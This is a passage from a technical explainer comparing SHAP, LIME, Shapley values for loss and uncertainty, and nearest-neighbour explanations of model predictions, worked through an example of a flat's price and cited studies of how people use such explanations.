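The shares, 250 + 35 + 15, add up to 300, the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. This is the additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive shares that satisfy two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets a share of zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

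Lundberg and Lee also show that SHAP can be computed as a version of LIME with different weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the cases where no features or all features are known. For our flat, this forces the linear fit to pass exactly through 250 and 300. The two coefficients must then add up to 50 and be as close as possible to 40 and 20, which makes them 35 and 15.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, which means 1,024 sets for ten features and more than a billion for 30. Kernel SHAP therefore usually draws a random sample of sets, so its results can also vary between runs. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling schemes that match the accuracy of the standard one with 5% to 50% as many sets.

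### Filling in the unknown features

Most models can't make a prediction with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill in values for the "unknown" ones. There are two main ways to do this:

marginal: v(S) = the average of f over all flats' values of the unknown features

conditional: v(S) = the average of f over the values found among flats that share the known features.

If only the area is known, the marginal version combines our 70 m² with the locations of all flats, including those in districts with no flats of this size. The conditional version uses only the locations of flats of 70 m². Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version but simplify the calculation by assuming the features are independent, which gives the marginal version. Jullum and colleagues report that almost all the software they reviewed computes only marginal values.

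The two versions agree if the features are independent but can differ greatly if they are not. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two features that always have the same value. In terms of flats, suppose that half are large and have a balcony, and the other half are small and have none. One model predicts 300 for large flats and 200 for small ones and ignores balconies. Another predicts 300 for flats with a balcony and 200 for those without, and ignores area. They agree on every real flat, but for a large flat with a balcony the shares are:

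| Model | Version | Area | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only area | Marginal | 50 | 0 |
| Uses only balcony | Marginal | 0 | 50 |
| Either one | Conditional | 25 | 25 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They hold that explaining a model means finding out what happens to its output when we change its inputs, and changing the balcony entry would not affect the first model's output. Rozenfeld (2024) also argues for the marginal version on causal grounds in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*.

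The marginal version has a different weakness. It relies on predictions for large flats without balconies, but the data contain none, so nothing in training determines those predictions. If the first model predicted 400 for such a flat, the marginal shares would change from 50 and 0 to 75 and −25, although its prediction for every real flat would be the same. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming features are independent can produce very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, and extend Kernel SHAP to estimate conditional values.

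Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue from two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional shares depends on the purpose. In the first, a model predicted who would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking can include features that the model ignores, and changing those has no effect. In the second, a Lasso model predicted a simulated drug response from the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The response depended on 40 of the genes. The conditional ranking found more of them, because a Lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest.

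A firm looking for faults in its pricing model would therefore usually want marginal values. Conditional values can help if the firm suspects that the model is using permitted features as a stand-in for a prohibited one. They are harder to compute because they require an estimate of how the unknown features vary given the known ones. Chen and colleagues mention one method that makes this estimate using a measure of similarity between cases, which brings back the problem of choosing a distance. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explores using large networks trained in advance to make predictions on new tables.

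### What a share can reveal about the model

A contribution of +35 from area does not mean that the model would predict a higher price for a slightly larger flat. If a model uses only area, predicts 300 for a flat of 70 m² and predicts 250 on average, additivity alone fixes area's share at 300 − 250 = 50. The share is the same whether the model predicts higher or lower prices for flats a little larger than 70 m².

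In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for every method that is additive and linear, including SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. The result applies when someone uses the shares to test whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature near the case in question. If the test is guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of rising models of any form, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 10% of falling ones, which is no better than random guessing.

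The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the shares do reveal the slope. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on any particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. In almost all of the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at detecting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. LIME and other local methods did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but none of the methods worked well on images.

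Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly. To find out whether it would value a larger flat more highly, we can enter 72 m² instead of 70. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, their formula implies that five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting an output change of at least 1% somewhere within a 5% change of one feature. The number of queries needed rises steeply if several features can change together, and they put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

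A share of zero is also easy to misread, because the feature may still have affected the estimate. If learning the area raised the estimate by 20 when it came first and lowered it by 20 when the location was already known, its Shapley value would be zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones, and concludes that they are likely to mislead decision makers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is slightly more favourable and accepts their use in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. One such setting is describing an average. For our flat, it is correct to say that learning the area raised the estimate by an average of 35 over the two orders.

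Ranking the features is also a problem when they are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. For example, a faithful ranking puts area on top for the first balcony model and the balcony on top for the second. Since the models are equally accurate, retraining could produce either one and so change the ranking. Reporting the two features as tied would avoid this instability, but the ranking would no longer be complete, because it would not put every pair in order.

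### When LIME and SHAP disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. Some of these conflicts arise because the methods explain different quantities. Aas and colleagues point out that SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average over all cases, whereas LIME divides the difference from the average over similar cases. If the model predicts 290 on average for flats similar to ours, SHAP has 50 to divide and LIME only 10. Area could then have a large share under SHAP and almost none under LIME, because the similar flats are about the same size, and both explanations would be correct.

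This reply doesn't cover disagreements caused by sampling noise, bins or implausible copies. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more closely on them. That might reduce confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong about the model.

Recent tests don't clearly show whether LIME or SHAP is more reliable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that both scored below the paper's stability threshold on a neural network trained on bank and credit data, and well below DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions through the network's layers. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found Kernel SHAP less robust than LIME and a third method.

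*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a result more favourable to SHAP. The study replaced exact ages with age bands and measured how much the share each method gave to age changed. As a control, it also reran both methods on unchanged data. The change exceeded the method's own sampling noise in all six conditions for SHAP, but in only two for LIME. Rerunning LIME on unchanged data altered its ranking of features more than the switch to age bands did. The switch changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP explanation in a large majority.

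## Neighbours and feature scores compared on the same decision

Suppose a valuer reviews our flat after the sale with both kinds of explanation to hand. SHAP starts from the average prediction of 250 and adds 35 for area and 15 for location, which gives 300. The neighbour report lists similar flats, their sale prices and the model's error on each. These are the figures for three versions of the local market, all with the same model:

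| Market | Sale price | SHAP: area, location | Neighbours' mean absolute residual | Neighbours' average residual | Our flat's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 300 | +35, +15 | 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Steady | 340 | +35, +15 | 4 | −0.4 | +40 |
| Erratic | 340 | +35, +15 | 40 | +5.2 | +40 |
| Underpriced | 340 | +35, +15 | 40 | +40 | +40 |

The SHAP shares are the same in every row because they depend only on the model's predictions. A valuer who saw only these shares could not tell a perfect prediction from one by a model that predicts 40 too low for every flat of this kind.

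Unlike feature scores, the neighbours do not separate the effects of individual features. Flat B has 69 m², dates from 1985 and sold for 290. Flat C, in the same district, has 72 m², dates from 1995 and sold for 320. The difference of 30 could come from the extra 3 m², the ten years, a view that the data doesn't record, or luck. If each square metre adds 3.5, area accounts for 10.5 of the difference, but the two sales alone cannot show that.

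*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a similar distinction in medical software. Designers can use either feature scores or similar cases when clinicians want to know why a system made a prediction, but similar cases are especially helpful when clinicians want real cases as evidence for a decision.

### Dividing an error among the features

Defenders of feature scores can reply that Shapley's formula works for any quantity we can calculate for every set of features, not just a prediction. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that divide up residuals, losses, variances and the widths of prediction intervals.

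The signed residual is a poor choice. It is the sale price minus the prediction, and the sale price cancels when we subtract one value from another because it is the same whichever features are known. Whether the flat sells for 300 or 340, the shares are −35 for area and −15 for location, which are the ordinary SHAP shares with their signs reversed.

The squared error does depend on the price. The average prediction is 250 with no features known, 290 with area, 270 with location and 300 with both. If the flat sells for 340, the squared errors of these four predictions are 8,100, 2,500, 4,900 and 1,600. Learning the area reduces the squared error by 5,600 if it comes first and by 3,300 if the location is already known. Averaging gives these shares:

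| Sale price | Area | Location | Total change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | −4,450 | −2,050 | −6,500 |
| 260 | +1,150 | +350 | +1,500 |

The model is off by 40 in both rows. For the sale at 340, both features moved the estimate towards the price, and for the sale at 260, they moved it away from the price. This adds information about the error but doesn't identify its cause. The shares for a sale at 340 are the same whether the true mean for such flats is 300, which would make the error pure noise, or 340, which would make it entirely due to the model. Averages over many sales are more useful, because noise would partly cancel and a feature that regularly increased the error would stand out.

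Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, point out another limitation of LossSHAP, the version of SHAP that explains losses. LossSHAP needs a large test set with known outcomes, which may be expensive or slow to collect. We would not know our flat's outcome until it sold.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the features

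Watson and colleagues instead divide a prediction's uncertainty among the features, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. In their motivating example, the outcome is normally distributed, with one feature, X, as its mean and another, Z, as its standard deviation. Ordinary SHAP gives all the credit to X because Z never changes the average prediction. But Z is needed to judge how far to trust the prediction.

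Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average surprisal of the possible outcomes. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is ln σ + 1.42 nats. Suppose half the flats in a city are in a steady district, where the standard deviation of prices is 4, and half are in an erratic one, where it is 40. The entropies are 2.81 and 5.11, with an average of 3.96. If area has no effect on the spread, the shares for a flat in the erratic district are 0 for area and 5.11 − 3.96 = +1.15 for location. In the steady district, the share for location is −1.15. Watson and colleagues prove that the shares always add up to the difference between the uncertainty for the case being explained and the average uncertainty.

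Shapley's formula can also divide data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately among the features. Suppose two models, trained on different samples, put the chance that our flat sells within a month at 90% and 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each model's forecast has an entropy of 0.325. The usual method counts the 0.325 as data uncertainty and the remaining 0.368, which comes from the models' disagreement, as model uncertainty. If both models had put the chance at 50%, all 0.693 would count as data uncertainty.

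In one experiment, Watson and colleagues simulated ten features, five of which determined only the mean of the outcome and five only its variance. They trained one model to predict the outcome and a second to predict the size of the first model's squared residuals. In each model, the shares of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero. In another experiment, they added noise to one feature in the test sets of four classification datasets, and the method correctly attributed the extra uncertainty to that feature.

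However, these shares can only be as accurate as the uncertainty estimate. In the underpriced market, a second model trained on squared residuals would include the first model's bias in its noise estimate, and Shapley's formula would divide this wrong total among the features.

More recent work extends the approach to predictions with several outputs. Suppose a model forecasts a flat's price for this year and next year. A long lease gives the two prices a correlation of 0.9, compared with zero without a lease, but doesn't change the spread in either year. If we analyse each year separately, the lease gets a share of zero. But the joint uncertainty is 0.83 nats lower with a lease, because knowing one price helps to predict the other. Koenen and colleagues therefore calculate three sets of shares: for each output separately, for each output given the earlier ones, and for all outputs jointly.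 They prove that the second set adds up to the third.

Other methods use different measures of uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reconstructs each patient's record and treats the reconstruction error on a feature as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. A second version multiplies each error by the feature's importance for the prediction, so an unusual value counts for less if the model makes little use of that feature. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that adds a variance output to a trained network and then explains that output. It also describes a study in which shares of uncertainty helped identify under-represented features, and retraining on a consolidated dataset then reduced the uncertainty.

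Model uncertainty can also make ordinary SHAP shares less trustworthy. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random noise to several datasets and calculated how much of the total absolute SHAP share went to the original features. If area and location had shares of 35 and 15 and a noise column had 10, the result would be 50/60, or 83%. This percentage was consistently lower for cases with high model uncertainty, because the noise columns received much more of the total.

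*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends withholding feature scores for such cases and telling the user that the model lacks training. In its example, a glass sample lies far from the training data on the two features that supposedly explain its prediction. A neighbour search would reveal the same problem by showing how far away the nearest cases are.

### Scoring features by leaving them out of the search

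Neighbour methods can produce feature scores too. The Howso method can search for neighbours using any set of features, so it can measure a feature's effect by searching with and without it. A feature's prediction contribution is the average change in the prediction from adding that feature to the search, taken over all sets of the other features. Hazard and colleagues describe it as an approximation of SHAP.

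We can calculate the contributions for our flat from the six sales used earlier to illustrate distances. To keep the example simple, every search uses all six, with the same deviations and category probabilities as before. The prediction is 305 with no features, when all six sales count equally, and 299 with area, year and district.

Adding the year lowers the prediction by 7.5 if the search uses no other feature, by 12.4 if it already uses area, by 9.2 if it already uses district, and by 15.4 if it already uses both. The average change is −11.1. The main reason for the drop is flat F, which dates from 2015 and sold for 380. It is only 1 m² larger than ours, so it is an excellent match in a search by area alone. Adding the year reduces flat F's weight to almost zero.

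An accuracy contribution is the average change in the absolute error instead of the prediction, so a negative value means that the feature helps:

| Measure | Area | Year | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction contribution | +5.8 | −11.1 | −0.2 |
| Accuracy contribution, if the flat sells for 300 | +3.0 | −7.4 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy contribution, if it sells for 340 | −5.8 | +11.1 | +0.2 |

Accuracy contributions depend on the sale price, while prediction contributions, like SHAP shares, don't. If the flat sells for 340, including the year makes the error larger, because it removes the one expensive sale from the comparison. The year may still be a useful feature, since that single price may be mostly noise. Accuracy contributions are more informative when averaged over many cases, and Hazard and colleagues use these averages to decide how much each feature should influence the search.

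Unlike SHAP, this approach doesn't need to fill in unknown features with values from other cases, because the search ignores them. It therefore never needs a prediction for an impossible flat. Hazard and colleagues compare it to removing a feature and retraining the model, except that they don't recalculate the deviations.

However, the contributions add up to −5.6, while the prediction changed by −5.9. The published formula, taken literally, weights every set of features equally, whereas Shapley's weights depend on the size of the set. Game theorists call the equally weighted version the Banzhaf value. The two methods agree when there are only two features, but they can differ greatly when there are many.

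### Removing the most important features

Hazard and colleagues tested their scores with ROAR (remove and retrain), which ranks the features by importance, removes the top ones, retrains the model on the rest and measures how much accuracy drops. A larger drop suggests a better ranking, with more of the useful information in the features removed.

They used XGBoost models and three random seeds. The table shows the mean absolute error on a diabetes dataset with ten features, taking the median of the three seeds:

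| Features removed | Prediction contributions | Accuracy contributions | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| 1 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 56.0 |

Removing the top half of the features raised the error by 24.4% when they were ranked by prediction contributions, 18.0% when ranked by accuracy contributions and 13.6% when ranked by SHAP. All three rankings did equally well when only two features were removed, probably because the top two were the same in each.

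The three methods differed little on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Removing 15 features lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.5% for prediction contributions, 95.6% for accuracy contributions and 94.7% for SHAP. The results table gives SHAP's loss as 0.9 percentage points, but 97.4 minus 94.7 is 2.7. If the 94.7% is correct, SHAP's ranking was the best of the three here. All these accuracies are consistent with a test set of 114 patients, in which one patient changes accuracy by about 0.9 points, so the methods differ by only one or two patients. The case for prediction contributions therefore depends almost entirely on the diabetes data.

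ROAR also judges importance by how much worse a retrained model predicts without the features, so it can give a low score to a method that correctly describes the original model. Suppose the database records area in two columns and the model uses only the first. SHAP may rank that column first, the floor number second and the duplicate last. If we remove the top two and retrain, the new model can use the duplicate and will predict almost as well as before. A method that ranked both area columns at the top would score much better.

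### A copied feature

Hazard and colleagues isolated this effect in a second experiment. They generated features A, C and D at random on different scales, made feature B by adding a very small amount of noise to a copy of A, and trained LightGBM on the data. SHAP gave B no importance. When they reordered the columns, SHAP gave B the importance and A none. Prediction contributions did not have this bias and, according to Hazard and colleagues, accurately reflected how useful the features were.

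They attribute SHAP's result to the "inductive bias" of LightGBM, meaning its built-in preference for some solutions over others. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that SHAP made a mistake. If the model ignores B, changing B will not change the prediction, so a share of zero is correct. An auditor investigating a typing error in B needs to know that the error could not have affected the estimate. SHAP's credit moved after the reordering because the model itself had changed.

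B can be useful for predicting the outcome even though its score is zero. A firm deciding which columns to keep should know that A and B are interchangeable, so it could drop either one but not both. Prediction contributions are better for this decision, although positive scores for both columns don't show that one of them is redundant.

This disagreement is more about whether a score should describe the model or the data than about neighbours. Conditional Shapley values, which account for correlations between features, would also divide the credit between A and B, as in the balcony example.

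When the most important piece of information in the database has many copies, equal weighting could rank it below a minor feature that has none. Suppose that knowing the area raises the estimate by 50, that the database contains ten identical copies of the area, and that any one copy is enough for the full effect. A copy then changes the prediction only if the search uses none of the other nine, which is true of one set in 512. Each copy's prediction contribution would be about 0.1, and all ten together would total only about 1. Conditional Shapley values would give each copy 5, for a total of 50.

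### Whether neighbours are the reason for the prediction

When the model is a nearest-neighbour method, the neighbours explain its prediction exactly. The predicted price of 300 for our flat is the weighted average of the sale prices of flats A, B, C and D, which anyone can check. We can also easily find how much each sale mattered by removing it. Without flat C, which sold for 320, the other three would give 291. Flat E would then have just enough weight to enter the neighbourhood, lowering the prediction to 289.

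*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using models of this kind wherever possible. If an explanation reproduced a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when. Even if the two always agreed, they might use different features.

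Rudin's example of the last point is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would prefer to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

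An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, and Rudin lists case-based reasoning, which includes nearest neighbours, among the promising types. Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often insignificant for structured data with meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The Howso results on tabular data also support Rudin's argument, at least for the version of the method tuned to a single target.

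Rudin's criticism applies directly to LIME, which builds a simpler substitute for the model. It applies only partly to SHAP, whose shares correctly divide the quantity that its formula defines and are not meant to reproduce the model for other cases. People may still wrongly read more into those shares.

Showing the neighbours may not make a prediction understandable, even with a true nearest-neighbour model. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of explanation becomes impractical when cases have hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which matter. A valuer who can compare two flats on three features cannot do the same with 800. Barceló and colleagues therefore study two kinds of feature-based explanation for nearest-neighbour models.

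A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other values are. Shapley shares do not give this guarantee. Suppose a database contains every combination of lift, balcony and garage, and that flats sell quickly only if they have a garage and at least one of the other two. A flat with none of the three gets the prediction "slow". The lack of a garage is a sufficient reason for this prediction, and so is the lack of both a lift and a balcony.

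A counterfactual explanation is a version of the case, ideally changed as little as possible, that gets a different prediction. Barceló and colleagues classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits by their single nearest neighbour. For one image, changing 13 pixels turned the prediction from a 4 into a 9, and these pixels showed which parts of the digit had mattered.

Such explanations can be hard to compute. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. For a fixed number of neighbours, the nearest counterfactual can be found efficiently when distance is measured in a straight line, but the problem is NP-complete when distance is the sum of the absolute differences. In practice, with a single neighbour, their software could explain predictions from datasets with hundreds of features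 and thousands of cases in under two minutes.

When neighbours are shown alongside a different type of model, they no longer explain its prediction exactly. Suppose a linear regression trained on 10,000 sales predicts 300 for our flat, and the firm displays four similar sales that average 300. The regression would have predicted almost the same price without those four sales, so they are not the reason it predicted 300, even though their average matches. They are still useful evidence about whether 300 is reasonable.

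Searching for neighbours in a network's own representation ties them more closely to its predictions. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, went further and replaced the final step of text-classifying networks with a vote among the nearest training cases. Accuracy barely changed. For one network, it fell from 86.7% to 86.6% on film reviews and from 81.2% to 81.0% on a test of logical inference. The vote then determined the prediction, although which cases voted still depended on the network.

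Wallace and colleagues also used the neighbours to score words. They deleted one word at a time and measured how much the share of neighbours supporting the prediction fell. In film reviews averaging about 20 words, this method highlighted 3.7 words on average, compared with 5.8 when the same test used the network's ordinary confidence. It was also less likely to mark "terribly" as negative in phrases such as "terribly charismatic". But it sometimes highlighted nothing when a review expressed the same opinion in several ways, because the neighbours still supported the prediction after any one word was deleted.

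In this method, the votes are the network's own predictions for the training cases. Strong agreement among the neighbours therefore shows that the network treats similar texts consistently, but it could still be wrong about all of them. To check whether its predictions are correct, we would have to use the true labels.

### What people do with the explanations

Even a correct explanation may lead to bad decisions, so researchers have tested how people use neighbours and feature scores. Suresh and colleagues, in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), compared neighbours with LIME in a study of three medical students and 11 physicians. The participants decided whether to accept the predictions of a neural network that classified recordings of single heartbeats as normal or as one of three abnormal types.

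Each participant used three displays. The LIME display showed the predicted type, its probability, and the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most. The neighbour display showed the 50 most similar training heartbeats and their types. The third display added a tool for editing the heartbeat and seeing how the neighbours changed. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the network had classified wrongly. The participants agreed with the network at these average rates:

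| Network's prediction | LIME | Neighbours | Neighbours and editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown LIME explanations, the participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven first leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves of the network's wrong one. One physician began to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the prediction was "normal", and found features that seemed to justify it. When shown the neighbours, participants often asked for more information about the patient instead of accepting a wrong prediction.

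The difference of 25 percentage points for wrong predictions is about 2.6 times its standard error if we treat the two displays as separate groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was small, and the displays differed in more than one way. The neighbour display showed the uncertainty through the mixture of types, which may have mattered more than the individual examples.

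The neighbours also confused participants in two situations, which correspond to different kinds of uncertainty. In the first, some heartbeats looked nearly identical but had different labels, because the physicians who labelled them had also seen the heartbeats before and after, while the network and the participants were given only a single heartbeat. This is data uncertainty due to an unrecorded feature, like the view in our running example. Several participants began to ask how the labels had been assigned, and one guessed that they were correct but based on information the network did not use.

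In the other situation, the heartbeat was of a rare abnormal type that made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the search often returned heartbeats that didn't look similar. Seeing these neighbours made the participants appropriately cautious, but they didn't realise that the cause was a lack of data until the researchers explained it afterwards.

Other studies disagree about which format is better. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) summarises three of them:

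| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin (2022) | Predicting reoffending | For people with some knowledge of the subject, feature contributions met more of the goals for a good explanation, which included understanding and well-judged trust |
| Chen et al. (2023) | Predicting income | Examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, compared with no AI help; feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong |
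| Cau et al. (2023) | Stock trading | When the AI was confident but wrong, people relied on it too much more often with examples than with feature-based or rule-based explanations |

The stock-trading result is directly relevant to the neighbour approach, because a few sales that match a confident estimate can make that estimate look well supported even if the neighbours were badly chosen or the model does not account for what makes the case different. Suresh and colleagues' display may have reduced this risk by showing 50 neighbours and their disagreements.

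*Comparables XAI* (2026) states that earlier studies found examples more effective than feature scores because examples are intuitive. The mixed results above suggest that this depends on the task, the user's knowledge and whether the AI is right. The paper proposes combining the two formats by showing, step by step, how the model's output changes between an example and the case in question.

For our flat, we could start from flat C and change its area from 72 to 70 m². If the model adds 3.5 for each square metre, the comparison price falls from 320 to 313. A second step could change the year from 1995 to 1990. Property valuers make similar adjustments by hand. The valuer would see a real sale and the model's estimate of each difference's effect, but the adjustments would be only as reliable as those estimates.

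None of these studies asked people to decide whether an error came from the data or the model. They measured agreement, accuracy, trust or understanding, so they can't show whether neighbours would help a valuer make that judgement.

### Data, privacy and cost

Showing neighbours to a user means showing other people's records. That may not matter for flats in a country where sale prices are public, but it would for patients. A firm could show ranges instead of exact values, or only the residuals, but this would make it harder to check how similar the neighbours are. SHAP also needs recorded cases to fill in unknown features, but the user sees only the scores.

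Both approaches can be slow. Hazard and colleagues' exact search has to consider every feature of every case in the worst case. They report that it matches or beats some tree-based searches on datasets of up to about 100,000 cases, but that they have to reduce or divide larger ones. SHAP needs more computation as the number of features grows. With 40 features, the exact share of a single feature depends on more than 500 billion sets of the others. Watson and colleagues note that because these sets are weighted so unevenly, sampling just over 0.1% of them can cover half the total weight, but reaching 90% takes more than half of the sets.

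| Explanation | Question it can answer | True outcomes needed | Access needed | Privacy risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | How did the features affect this prediction? | None | The model, and usually some recorded features | Low if the user sees only scores | Many predictions per case |
| Shares of the loss | Which features moved the prediction towards or away from the outcome? | The outcome of the case itself | As for SHAP | Low if the user sees only scores | As for SHAP |
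| Shares of the uncertainty | Which features make this prediction uncertain? | Usually past outcomes, to estimate the uncertainty | As for SHAP, plus an uncertainty estimate | Low if the user sees only scores | As for SHAP, plus estimating the uncertainty |
| Neighbours and their outcomes | What happened in similar cases? | Outcomes of the neighbours | Recorded cases and a distance | High if the user sees the records | One search per case |
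| Neighbours' residuals | How large are errors on similar cases, and do they share a direction? | Outcomes of the neighbours, plus that of the case to judge its own error | Recorded cases and predictions made without them | Moderate, since prices can be worked out from residuals and predictions | One search, plus a prediction for each neighbour |
| Prediction contributions | How does including a feature in the search change the prediction? | Outcomes of the recorded cases | Recorded cases and a distance | Low if the user sees only scores | One search for each set of features |
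| Accuracy contributions | Which features make predictions more accurate? | Outcomes of the recorded cases and of the cases being tested | Recorded cases and a distance | Low if the user sees only scores | One search for each set of features, usually over many cases |
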